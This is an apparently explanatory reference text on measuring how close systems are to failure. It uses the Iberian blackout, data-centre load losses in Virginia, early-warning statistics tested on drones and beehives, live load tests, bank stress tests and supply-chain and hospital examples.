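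Albustami and Taha tested whether software could have warned of the Iberian collapse. Their method estimates, for each plausible event, whether protection systems would disconnect any plant before the controls could respond. In a model built to reproduce the Iberian conditions, the method flagged the drop in renewable output that started the collapse, along with 45 of the other 73 events it checked. An operator would not have known which event would cause a collapse, but would have learned that the grid was fragile, which could have been enough to justify starting more plants. However, the simulation was designed with hindsight, and the method needs data from inside plants that Spain's operator often lacked.

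The reports describe rules and equipment that hadn't kept up with the growth of wind and solar power, and they don't support calling this over-optimisation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the idea that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. Cost did influence which plants were running. Market schedules took 15 gas-fired units offline between 8:00 and 10:00 that morning, and the operator could have paid other plants to run to help control voltage. EPRI found no public explanation of why it didn't. In April 2026 Spain's regulator opened proceedings against the grid operator and several power companies, which may show whether anyone was trying to save money.

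### Data centres and the shrinking reserve

Electricity demand in North America is now growing faster than planners expected. NERC's latest ten-year assessment, which Utility Dive summarised, forecasts that the summer peak will rise by 224 GW, or 24%, mostly because of new data centres. Robb (2026) told Congress in March that 13 of the 23 areas NERC assesses face problems securing enough capacity over the next decade.

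A 24% rise is large compared with the margins. If MISO's winter peak grew by 24% and its capacity stayed at 134.7 GW, its margin would fall from 19% to minus 4%. Keeping the margin at 19% would take about 32 GW of new capacity.

The shrinking reserve is so far mostly a forecast, and the demand growth behind it may turn out too high. NERC's growth forecast is at least 69% above the one it made a year earlier, and developers may never build some of the data centres they announce. On the supply side, Grid Strategies' *A Preliminary Review of Seasonal Capacity Supply* objects that NERC assumes less new generation than other forecasts do. For the near term, *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC saw no high-risk regions for summer 2026 and an improved outlook for the winter. ENB Research Desk counts ten US grid emergency alerts of the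 most serious level in 2025, down from 21 in 2024.

### When data centres leave the grid at once

Data centres have already caused a different problem by disconnecting at the same time. On the evening of 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. The line's automatic controls cut the power and then tried several times to restore it, which is normal because many faults clear by themselves. This fault didn't, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

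Data centres protect their computers from such dips with batteries and backup generators. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that many also count the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, the site switches to its own power until someone manually reconnects it to the grid. In that incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours, out of about 1,500 MW that left in all.

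The grid coped. Frequency rose only from about 60 to 60.047 Hz, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that raises it. But NERC notes that planners had prepared to lose large power stations, but not so much demand. In N-1 terms, the fault was the loss of one line, and both the line's protection and the data centres' protection worked as intended. The slack that kept each data centre running disturbed the grid because so many used it at once.

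A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of demand dropped off the grid after a line fault in the same area. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that it was the largest load transfer PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. The local utility, Dominion, lost 22% of its demand within about a minute. Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, and PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes.

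Dominion's preliminary timeline shows demand falling by 2,970 MW, then by another 1,099 MW about a minute later. PJM attributes the second loss to high voltage caused by the first. If so, it was a small cascade like the one in Spain, except that consumers disconnected instead of power stations. But the second loss also came about ten seconds after the last failed attempts to restore the line, so another voltage dip may have caused it. The cause matters for the next event because voltage dips end when attempts to restore the line stop, whereas in a high-voltage cascade each loss of demand can raise the voltage and cause further losses.

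PJM says the data centres should have stayed connected. According to its account, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said "they are disconnecting too early". NERC has already ordered grid companies to act on the risk, and it plans to file its first standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026. Those cover connection requirements and the data planners need for their models. A requirement for the minimum voltage disturbance a site must tolerate isn't due until 2027.

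AI adds a further strain because thousands of processors in a training run tend to work and pause together. Energy Central's *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* reports that their demand can change by hundreds of megawatts in seconds, usually without warning to the grid operator. Planning reserves don't help much because the problem is the speed of the change, not the size of the peak. If the changes are regular, they could in principle also drive an oscillation, as the solar plant's controls did in Spain.

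Data centres can also provide slack, like the buildings in RAND's simulations. Skinner explains in *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* that, in an emergency, US operators can seek federal authority to make data centres switch to backup generators as a last resort. The same switch caused trouble in Virginia because it came without warning on a morning when supply was ample, but it can help during a shortage if operators request it and can stagger it.

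### Line ratings that follow the weather

Software can also help existing lines serve new demand. A power line's *rating* is the most power it can carry without overheating and sagging dangerously. Planners have traditionally fixed ratings for a whole season by assuming a hot day with little wind. *Dynamic line ratings* use sensors, forecasts and software to recalculate the limit as the weather changes.

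A simple model shows how much this can add. A wire produces heat in proportion to the square of its current and loses heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter it is than the air. Suppose a line is allowed to reach 80°C and its fixed rating of 1,000 MW assumes air at 40°C. On a 10°C day the wire can be 70 degrees hotter than the air instead of 40, so the limit rises by a factor of √(70/40), to about 1,320 MW. Wind can raise it further.

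The method appeals to operators because it uses existing capacity to deliver cheaper power that would otherwise be stuck behind a full line, without waiting years for a new one. It can also show when the fixed rating is too high. If the air reaches 45°C, the same line can safely carry only about 935 MW, and an operator who trusts the fixed rating would overload it. In 2021 the US energy regulator ordered grid companies to start adjusting ratings for air temperature, which is a simpler version of the same idea.

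The objection is that the old method left unplanned headroom. On the 10°C day, the line could carry 320 MW more than the N-1 check assumed, which could cover a second failure or a mistake in the model. Once operators sell those 320 MW, that extra protection is gone, though the N-1 margin remains. An unexpected drop in wind may also lower the limits of several parallel lines at once. The extra current also makes the line absorb about 75% more reactive power, so a grid that fills its lines needs more voltage support.

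Accidental headroom is unreliable, though, because it is largest on cold, windy days and disappears on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioning often pushes demand to its peak. Losing it matters more where demand peaks in winter. Operators there could release part of the extra capacity and keep the rest as a reserve that they include in their calculations. For example, capping the line at 1,200 MW on the 10°C day would still add 20% to its old rating and leave 120 MW in reserve.

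## Can statistics reveal a thin margin before failure?

Grid operators can calculate a margin from a model of the grid, but most organisations have no such model of themselves, and a worn or altered system may no longer match its designers' model. Some researchers therefore look for a warning in the data alone. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the point where they stop recovering, a pattern physicists call *critical slowing down*. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed it as a common warning of sudden change in lakes, the climate, the brain and financial markets.

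### How slow recovery shows up in data

Nobody needs to push a system on purpose to see how it recovers, because small disturbances arrive all the time. Suppose a depot usually has 500 parcels waiting, and random events move the number up or down each day. Staff work off any excess at a rate r, so an excess of 100 parcels shrinks to 100 × e^(−r) by the next day, and then a new disturbance arrives:

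gap tomorrow = e^(−r) × gap today + new disturbance.

The smaller r is, the more each day's gap resembles the one before it. The lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the previous one, equals e^(−r). The swings also grow, because old disturbances are still there when new ones arrive. Their variance V has to satisfy V = e^(−2r) × V + variance of the new disturbances, which gives

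V = variance of the new disturbances / (1 − e^(−2r)).

| Recovery rate r, per day | Time to halve a gap | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, as a multiple of the disturbances' own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 days | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 7 days | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 69 days | 0.99 | 50 |

If the depot loses staff and r falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows almost fivefold, even though the disturbances are no larger than before. At r = 0 a gap never closes. The single-server queue at the start of this reference behaves similarly, taking far longer to settle as its spare capacity disappears.

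Detecting a rise in autocorrelation can take many readings. An autocorrelation of a, measured from n readings, has a typical error of about √((1 − a²)/n). Distinguishing a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 from chance with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 126 readings before the change and 126 after. A drone that records its motors 500 times a second collects all 252 in about half a second, but a firm that counts its stock once a week needs almost five years.

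### A pendulum, pushed towards failure

The cleanest tests use machines, because researchers can bring a machine close to failure on purpose and repeat the experiment. Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, simulated a pole hinged to a cart. Software keeps the pole upright by moving the cart, much as a person balances a broom on one hand. The software plans the next 0.8 seconds, carries out the first step and then plans again. Its plans don't account for a short lag in the motor, and its measurements contain noise.

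The team thinned the margin in two ways. In the first experiment, they multiplied the force that makes the pole topple. In the second, they made the cart lighter, so that the pole falls too fast for the software and motor to keep up. They ran each setting 100 times and measured the lag-1 autocorrelation of the motor's force.

| Setting | Runs in which the pole fell | Average tilt, in thousandths of a radian | Median autocorrelation |
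|---|---|---|---|
| Toppling force × 0.5 | 0% | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| Toppling force × 1 (normal) | 0% | 2.4 | 0.74 |
| Toppling force × 2 | 0% | 2.8 | 0.79 |
| Toppling force × 2.5 | 0% | 10.3 | 0.83 |
| Toppling force × 3 | 98% | not meaningful | not measured |
| Cart of 3 kg | 0% | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| Cart of 2 kg (normal) | 0% | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| Cart of 1 kg | 0% | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| Cart of 0.2 kg | 1% | 18.4 | 0.79 |
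| Cart of 0.1 kg | 100% | not meaningful | not measured |

In the first experiment, the autocorrelation rose before any pole fell. At twice the normal force, it had risen while the tilt still looked healthy. By 2.5 times the normal force, the tilt had quadrupled, and anyone watching the pole could have seen trouble. The autocorrelation therefore gave an earlier warning than watching the pole did, but by only one force setting.

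The readings don't convert into a distance from failure. The same normal cart and pole scored 0.74 in one experiment and 0.71 in the other, where the cart started in a slightly different position. At a score of 0.79, there were no falls when the team raised the toppling force and one fall in 100 when they lightened the cart. There were also no falls at 0.83, the highest score in the table.

The theory says the autocorrelation should approach 1 at the tipping point, but the measured value depends heavily on how an analyst prepares the data. Van Beers and colleagues give rules for this, which earlier work mostly lacked:

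- Measure what the controller does, such as the motor's force, or another variable known to reflect the failure.
- Choose a frequency F above which the controller's normal corrections are no longer important, and subtract a moving average over D readings to remove everything slower. D should be at most the number of readings per second divided by 4F.
- Calculate the autocorrelation over a sliding window of at least 8D readings.

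For the pendulum, with 100 readings a second and F at 6.25 per second, D is 4 and the window is 32 readings. The formula above gives a typical error of about 0.12 for one window, which is more than the rise from 0.74 to 0.83. The medians are informative because they combine many windows, but an operator looking at a single window would learn very little. A longer window reduces this error but can miss a brief lapse. Subtracting the moving average also removes much of the evidence of a slow instability.

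### Drones with damaged propellers

The same team simulated a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, and weakened one of them. The drone could still hover after losing 90% of that propeller's thrust, but it lost control in every figure of eight at 80% loss, and at 90% it also failed every spiral. The autocorrelation of the motor speeds had already risen during hovering, which suggests that an easy task can reveal a weakness that would otherwise show only in a harder one.

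Real flights only partly supported this. The team cut pieces off one propeller's blades, reducing its thrust by 14.6% in one version and 21.5% in another. They flew five hovering flights and five figures of eight with each damaged version and with an intact propeller. They used 500 readings a second, a D of 6 and a window of 48 readings, about a tenth of a second.

With a 21.5% loss, the autocorrelation during hovering was clearly higher than normal. In the figure of eight, three of the five flights crashed, and in the other two the drone kept shooting upwards out of control. With a 14.6% loss, the autocorrelation during hovering was no different from a healthy drone's. It rose only in the figure of eight, which the drone still flew well, so a hover test alone would not have detected the loss.

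A larger set of flights gives a better idea of the signal's reliability. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues flew a similar drone 247 times with 0%, 10% or 15% of one blade's tip missing. The drone consistently lost control with about 30% missing, and occasionally with 15% missing in demanding conditions. For each flight, they took the median autocorrelation of each of the four motors. A reading from a damaged drone was higher than one from a healthy drone 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15% damage. Chance would give 50%.

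Those figures are statistically solid but would make a weak alarm. If the readings follow bell curves with equal spread, and an operator sets the threshold so that one healthy reading in ten triggers the alarm, it would catch about one in six readings at 10% damage and four in ten at 15%. It could do better in practice, because the damaged motor accounts for most of the rise and the comparison mixes its readings with those of three healthy motors. The data leave out flights that crashed, so they probably miss some of the worst cases.

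The signal detected problems that nobody had introduced on purpose. Damage to the rear propellers raised it more than damage to the front ones, most likely because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear motors work harder. But as van Beers and colleagues acknowledge, a rise doesn't show what is wrong or how much margin remains. The method also needs a baseline from a healthy drone. A drone that already had little margin when it left the factory may fail before its readings have changed noticeably.

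### Controllers that hide the trend

With 10% damage, the drone followed almost the same path as an intact one. While a controller keeps a variable steady, that variable is the worst one for detecting trouble. The controller compensates for damage through the motors, so the drone researchers measure those. They cite the crash of a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 in Indonesia in January 2021, which investigators blamed on a build-up of faults together with control systems that overcompensated and reacted late.

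Honeybees keep their hive at about 35°C in summer, and sensors record the temperature cheaply, so some researchers have proposed it as a gauge of a colony's health. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. In several hives, the temperature stayed steady from August to October while the number of bees fell.

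The team scored each indicator on how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. With readings every 20 minutes, autocorrelation scored 0.38 and variance 0.53. With daily averages, they scored 0.48 and 0.32. A score below 0.5 means that the supposed warning tended to be stronger in the hives that survived. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, which scored 0.66 with 20-minute readings and 0.57 with daily averages.

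Even that made a poor alarm, although the team picked the best threshold after they knew the outcome. With the 20-minute readings, it gave a lasting alarm in all ten hives. With daily averages, it gave a lasting alarm in three of the five hives that failed and in all five that survived, since healthy hives cool in autumn too. Proverbio and colleagues see some promise in the timing, because alarms in healthy hives tended to come closer to the seasonal drop, but ten hives are too few to rely on that.

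Their simulations help to explain the failure. Model colonies slow down before they collapse, as the theory requires, but a year of data gave no lasting, statistically significant signal at any sampling rate. In a much longer simulation, the signal took about 1,600 days to become clear, whereas the mites can kill a real colony in one or two years. The hive temperatures also drifted slowly at random, which looks much like slow recovery.

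### Failures that give no warning

Critical slowing down appears only when the margin shrinks gradually. A sudden fault, such as a broken propeller or a severed cable, produces no such trend. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) lists two further cases. A run of random shocks can push a system past its tipping point while its recovery rate is still normal, and conditions can change faster than the system can follow. The second case matters for software that trims buffers, because the software may remove a margin in days, while detecting the change takes months of data.

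Spare minutes in a timetable help a late train catch up sooner, but some kinds of slack don't affect the speed of recovery at all. Suppose a seal maker refills its shelf to the same level at the start of every period and records how many seals are left at the end. If it cuts that level from 47 seals to 23, every figure in the record drops by 24, but the variance and autocorrelation stay the same as long as the shelf doesn't run empty. Similarly, a protective switch that disconnects a power plant at a fixed voltage has no effect until it trips. In such cases, it is much better to measure the distance to the limit directly.

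In other collapses, recovery slows beforehand, but the recorded data may not show it. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed that the usual warning signals can be absent before a collapse even in fairly simple ecological models. Recovery slows only for disturbances that shift the variables in a particular combination, and the recorded variable may be only a small part of that combination. They add that the knowledge needed to choose the right variable is often available only after the collapse.

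The usual warning signs can even reverse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which recovery becomes faster, and variance and autocorrelation fall, as the transition approaches. This happens, for example, when the range from which the system can recover shrinks but the pull back to normal gets no weaker. Falling autocorrelation therefore does not prove that the margin is growing. Artime and colleagues also note that, in networks, warning signs are harder to find for more abrupt collapses.

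### Warnings that mean nothing

False alarms get less attention because researchers tend to study systems that collapsed, and this selection can mislead them. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Conditions never changed, so no margin was shrinking, but in 266 runs the population died out by chance. The records from just before these collapses often showed rising variance and autocorrelation, more often than records from the simulation as a whole.

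This happens because a population can only get from its normal size to the threshold by chance through a string of losses close together. Each reading is then lower than the last, which raises the autocorrelation, and the large departure from its normal size raises the variance. The warning was misleading even though those populations did collapse, because when it appeared, each of them was still more likely to recover. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), by the same two ecologists, adds that any unusually large swing can give the same false impression, whether or not a collapse follows.

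This casts doubt on some of the best-known evidence. The finding that autocorrelation rose before eight abrupt shifts in the Earth's ancient climate did much to popularise the method. But the records came from periods known to end in a shift, so they don't show how often autocorrelation rises without one following. Without that count, nobody can say how reliably a rise predicts a shift.

False alarms also have more ordinary causes. If week-long sales campaigns start to cause surges in the depot's parcel arrivals, its autocorrelation will rise even though staff clear any excess as quickly as ever. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, found classes of systems that always show warning signals without having any critical transition. Filling gaps in a record with estimated values also adds artificial autocorrelation.

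The usual statistical test adds to the problem. Analysts calculate autocorrelation in a sliding window along the data and check whether it keeps rising. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) point out in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that the test assumes successive values are independent, but neighbouring windows share most of their data. With enough data, the test will find a "significant" trend whether or not one exists.

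They propose fitting two models to the record, one with a steady recovery rate and one in which it declines, and simulating both many times to show how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss a real decline. When they applied a version of the second model to the 266 chance collapses, it found no decline in any of them. They don't claim that the method is immune to the bias, and it assumes a particular kind of tipping point. But unlike a rising line on a chart, it gives the operator error rates.

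Tests on other real data have had mixed results. Lakes that suddenly turn from clear to murky are the textbook example of a tipping point, but O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* that the method is of limited use there. A study of two major currency pairs, cited by the pendulum researchers, found that poorly chosen settings can hide an approaching transition. Swings on the Iberian grid were weakly damped before the blackout, but this pointed to a different kind of failure from the one that happened.

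### Detectors, hits and false alarms

A neural network trained on examples of failure may detect warning patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, compared four such networks with a detector based on autocorrelation at recognising when a drone was about to lose control because it was spinning too fast.

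The detector compares recent autocorrelation readings with two reference patterns, one from healthy flights and one from the moment control is lost. On 49 flights that ended in loss of control, its alarm was well timed on 48 and came before the dangerous spin began on the other. The networks, which had trained on data from the same type of drone, timed between 17 and 43 of the alarms correctly and gave the rest too early. On six normal flights, the detector correctly raised no alarm on five, while the networks did so on between none and four.

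The detector needed no examples of failure. On a second drone, the team replaced the real pattern of failing readings with a theoretical guess that they would fall between 0.9 and 1, and the detector still caught all 34 failures. It also caught all eight failures on two other drones with a different fault, although the team had to shorten its data windows for one of them. Its forecasts of the time left before failure carried over less well, and on one drone they were wrong by about three seconds on average.

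The team chose the detector's settings by trying many combinations. If they tried them on the same flights, the 48 out of 49 result somewhat overstates the detector's performance, and the results on the two other drones are a fairer test. The average warning on the first drone was 0.44 seconds, which is plenty of time for a controller that acts thousands of times a second but far too short for a human pilot.

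Altogether, the detector gave a timely alarm on 90 of 91 failing flights and a false one on 5 of 31 normal flights. Failures are rarer in ordinary use than in an experiment, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. If 5 flights in 1,000 were heading for loss of control, the detector would catch all five and raise about 160 false alarms on the rest, and only one alarm in 33 would be real. The false alarm rate may well be lower in gentle flying, because the normal flights in the tests were often deliberately aggressive and one of the false alarms came from worrying oscillations in a drone that did have a fault.

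Whether one real alarm in 33 is good enough depends on how the operator responds. If the response always prevents the failure, acting on every alarm is worthwhile when a failure is more than 33 times as harmful as a response. Slowing a drone for a few seconds easily meets that condition. Cancelling a week of hospital operations might not, and grounding an airline's fleet almost certainly wouldn't.

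### When calm makes the margin thinner

All these methods look for growing swings and count a quiet record as a good sign, but in finance a quiet period can itself thin the margin. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov called this the *volatility paradox* in 2014. In their model economy, specialist investors buy assets partly with borrowed money. When outside risks are low, they borrow more and keep a thinner cushion of their own capital. A loss then forces them to sell, which pushes prices down and causes further losses, so crises can be just as severe as in a riskier economy.

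Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100 and keeps capital equal to three times the typical monthly swing in their value. With swings of 2%, it keeps 6 of its own capital and borrows 94. Markets then calm, and the swings halve to 1%. The same rule now requires only 3 of capital.

| | Swings of 2% | Swings of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's own capital | 6 | 3 |
| Typical monthly swing in that capital | 33% | 33% |
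| Assets it must sell after a 1% loss to restore its ratio | 16 | 32 |
| Fall in prices that would bankrupt it | 6% | 3% |

The resilience margin has halved, yet the market looks calmer and the fund's results vary exactly as much as before. If all funds follow the same rule, a 1% loss now forces twice as many sales. The ratio of capital to assets would show the change immediately.

This adds a mechanism to Minsky's account of prosperity turning into fragility, because here low measured risk directly determines how much people borrow. Not every calm market is dangerous. If the swings have become smaller for lasting reasons, the fund is no more likely than before to lose all its capital in an ordinary month, though it is more exposed to shocks that don't shrink along with the everyday swings.

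Software that sizes buffers from recent variation follows the same rule as the fund. Google's Autopilot sets memory limits from recent use, and an inventory system that keeps a fixed number of standard deviations in reserve cuts the reserve whenever demand has been steady. A monitor that compares the buffer with recent variation will then report the same healthy ratio after every cut. The monitor also needs to compare the buffer with a shock of fixed size, such as the worst week of the past ten years.

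### When to trust the signal

A rise in autocorrelation deserves attention if something is known to wear the margin away gradually, as blade damage does, and if losing that margin would slow recovery. An operator can often check whether recovery would slow by reasoning, as with the shelf of seals, before collecting any data. As a rough rule, the operator also needs several hundred readings over the time the margin takes to disappear, spaced closely enough to catch a disturbance before it fades.

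The choice of variable matters as much as the amount of data. In a controlled system, the variable should measure the effort needed to keep the system steady. For a railway, that might be how often controllers reassign crews each day, since punctuality can look fine while they work harder to protect it.

Comparison with similar systems that didn't fail also helps. Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeated experiments for this reason, and comparison with surviving hives exposed the problem with the bee alarms. An operator should set the window lengths and threshold beforehand, then count how often the alarm sounds in systems that turn out to be fine. If the signal appears only with certain settings, it is probably an artefact of the analysis.

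A cloud company running a thousand copies of the same program comes closest to meeting these conditions. It gets readings every second, has plenty of healthy copies for comparison, and can deliberately overload a few to learn how the readings change before failure. It would still have to measure a new baseline after each software update. A national economy is at the other extreme, because there is only one copy and output figures mostly come once a quarter. Collecting 126 readings at that rate takes more than 31 years, and by then the economy would hardly be the same system.

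## How can tests and daily records measure a margin?

A statistical signal can take hundreds of readings to appear, and few organisations can wait that long. They can measure their margin faster by deliberately disturbing the system and seeing how much it can withstand. Where that is too dangerous, they can work through the disturbance on paper, or look for signs of strain in the records they already keep.

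### Tests on live services

In a *load test*, engineers raise the load on a system until its performance starts to suffer. They can use artificial requests, but these may not behave like real ones. Kehoe reports in *TrafficShift* that LinkedIn engineers could not learn enough about the capacity of a whole data centre by putting artificial load on single services. They began to move live traffic between data centres instead, to see how the busier ones performed.

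Facebook automated this method with software, described in *Kraken* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2016), that shifts live users to a data centre in steps and checks response times and error rates between steps. If a server normally handles 200 requests a second and stays healthy up to 320, its margin is 120 requests a second, or 60% of its normal load. Brief steps can overstate the margin, because when a server is near its limit, its queue takes a long time to reach its full length.

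The main drawback of load tests on live systems is the risk to real users. The feedback loop at Twitter began with a load test on a busy day. Automatic checks reduce the risk and make tests easy to repeat. @Scale's *Live Traffic Load-Testing*, a summary of a talk by Facebook engineers, mentions 80,000 tests a day across hundreds of services.

Engineers who have measured spare capacity may be tempted to use it. Kraken helped Facebook raise hardware utilisation by over 20%. Suppose three data centres share traffic equally and each runs at 60% of capacity. If one fails, the other two rise to 90%. Load tests on single servers might show that they can safely run at 72%, a fifth more. But if all three data centres ran at 72%, losing one would push the others to 108% of capacity.

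Facebook tests for that loss by *fault injection*, which means causing a failure on purpose. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes *drain tests*, in which software treats a healthy data centre as if it were failing and moves its traffic elsewhere. The company runs several a week, at different hours and for different lengths of time, and picks the data centre that has gone longest without one. Every quarter, a harsher *storm test* also stops data copying and cuts the data centre off from the rest of the network. Google and Amazon run similar exercises once a year, each lasting several days. *Meta's Next-generation Realtime Monitoring and Analytics* describes smaller tests, in which engineers took 10% of one system's machines offline to check that it recovered.

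A drain test shows how long it takes to move traffic out of a data centre, whether the other data centres have room for it, and which services have unrecorded dependencies on one another. Users should notice nothing, and if they do, engineers look for the cause and test again. The first tests covered only the web servers, took more than ten hours and sometimes disrupted the service.

These tests rely on the other data centres being healthy. If a faulty update had reached all of them, none could safely take the traffic, which is one reason Facebook releases software in stages by location. A drain test also doesn't add a further shock while the remaining data centres carry the extra traffic. If they run at 90% of capacity and callers can double the load by retrying, a brief fault could leave them overloaded even after it ends.

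### Stress tests for banks

Regulators can't push a real bank to the edge of failure to see how it copes, so they calculate the effects of a crisis instead. The 2026 US stress test covers 32 banks. Retail Banker International describes the test's scenario as a deep global recession with increased risks in commercial property, housing and company debt. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates each bank's losses, revenues and remaining capital in that scenario.

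Suppose a bank has capital equal to 12% of its assets, weighted by their risk, and the hypothetical recession in the Fed's stress test would reduce this to 8%. If the legal minimum is 4.5%, the bank would still have 3.5 percentage points to spare. The Fed also uses the result to set the *stress capital buffer*, which a bank must hold on top of the minimum.

The tests may have made banks safer. In a speech reported by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, Fed governor Michael Barr said that large banks' capital ratios had risen from 5% to 12% or more since the global financial crisis, and that the stress test had contributed directly. Regulators tightened other capital rules in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the test.

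The Fed's stress test largely leaves out coupling between banks. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, notes that it doesn't include the contagion that would follow if several large banks were in trouble at once. He argues that the Fed should therefore choose cautious assumptions elsewhere in its models.

A *reverse stress test* starts from a failure and works back to what could cause it. The European Central Bank (ECB) ran one with 110 banks in 2026. Each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cut its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. In past years when EU banking sectors lost capital, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

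The results are the scenario and the severity needed to cause the loss. A bank that needs an extreme shock to lose 3 points may be very safe, or its model may understate the effect of bad news. The ECB would worry about a weak model, but it can't tell which explanation applies from the severity figure alone. The exercise added relatively little work for banks, because it replaced a simulation they would have had to submit anyway.

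A reverse test can only include causes that someone thinks of. About a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, an important oil route. In *Crisis?*, Pielichata (2026) criticises the exercise for overlooking the strait and reports that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. But the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, which was not necessarily the most likely one.

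The banks' rescue plans also overlapped. About 59% of the 110 banks would suspend or cut dividends, 40% (44 banks) would sell loans or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. Each plan looks reasonable by itself, but the ECB warns that such actions work less well when many banks take them in the same crisis. Several banks also predicted hardly any strain on their cash while losing 3 points of capital, although the two problems often occur together.

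### How long a factory can last without a part

Suppose a plant holds five days' worth of a part, and its only supplier would need 14 days to recover from a fire. A fire there would stop the plant for nine days. The plant's daily output was just as high last year, when it held 14 days' worth and would have lost no production, so output records don't reveal the lost margin.

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) applies this comparison to Ford. It defines *time to survive* as the longest time the system can run without loss after a particular site fails, and *time to recover* as the time the site needs to return to full function. In the example, time to survive is 5 days and time to recover is 14 days.

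Their software represents Ford's supply chain as a network and removes one site at a time for as long as that site would take to recover. It calculates the best response, such as moving stock, using other suppliers or idling a less important plant, and records how many vehicles would be lost. Nobody has to estimate how likely a fire or flood is. Ford's managers thought that a traditional risk analysis of more than 4,000 supplier sites would take two or three years and be out of date when it was finished.

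Of Ford's 4,534 supplier sites, 2,773 would have caused no loss if disrupted, and 408 would have caused a very high loss. The damage had little to do with how much Ford spent at a site. One of the worst exposures was a cheap sensor that buyers had given little attention. Ford added about 1,500 sites to the group its risk managers watch more closely, and found that over 400 sites in its monitoring programme posed hardly any risk.

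The method took three years to develop with Ford, but it runs mostly on data the company already had, such as stock levels and parts lists. Its weakest input is the time to recover, because suppliers tend to underestimate it. The next table uses three invented parts to show why the time to survive helps.

| Part | Time to survive | Supplier's estimate of time to recover | Days lost | Days lost if recovery takes twice as long |
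|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat frame | 5 days | 14 days | 9 | 23 |
| Sensor | 16 days | 14 days | 0 | 12 |
| Paint | 40 days | 14 days | 0 | 0 |

The paint supplier's estimate hardly matters, so Ford's staff can spend their time questioning the other two. But Simchi-Levi and colleagues also suggest that firms could save money by cutting stock where the time to survive is long. If a planner cut the paint stock to 16 days, the predicted loss would stay at zero, but the paint would be as exposed to a wrong estimate as the sensor is.

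The calculation also assumes that Ford responds as well as possible, which is unlikely in the first days of a crisis. Ford knows much less about its suppliers' suppliers, where a shared weak point may lie. Simchi-Levi and colleagues report benefits in finding risks and redirecting attention, but they don't show that later disruptions did less damage.

### When a hospital "goes solid"

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a large US hospital where an operation was ending but the patient couldn't leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. It was full partly because a patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a man who was ready to leave and waiting for a relative to drive him home.

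The phrase "going solid" comes from nuclear power stations, where a boiler goes solid when water fills it completely. Without steam to cushion changes in pressure, the boiler becomes hard to control. In a hospital, each unit usually cushions the others. When all are full, a small delay in one becomes a problem for the rest.

A hospital could measure its margin by using transfer records to count how often one patient's move has to wait for another's. Bed counts for single units are a poorer measure, since a full ward is harmless if the next one has room. Cook and Rasmussen wrote that measures of "going solid" would help researchers, but didn't propose a specific one.

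Woods (2019) uses *capacity for manoeuvre* to mean the range of responses a unit still has. A unit could therefore record each day how many responses it has left. A full hospital that already relies on overtime, agency staff and postponed operations may have only one, sending patients elsewhere, even if nobody has yet come to harm. Fire commanders similarly keep crews in reserve, because help usually comes too late if they wait until they are certain they need it before requesting it.

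### Records that operators already keep

Most organisations hold data that could show a shrinking margin, although they often collect it for other purposes.

| Record | What to count | Evidence in the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Time at limits | Days above a fixed level of use | More deaths in very full German and Mexican hospitals |
| Stock cover | Days of stock, against the supplier's recovery time | French firms with larger stocks coped better in 2020 |
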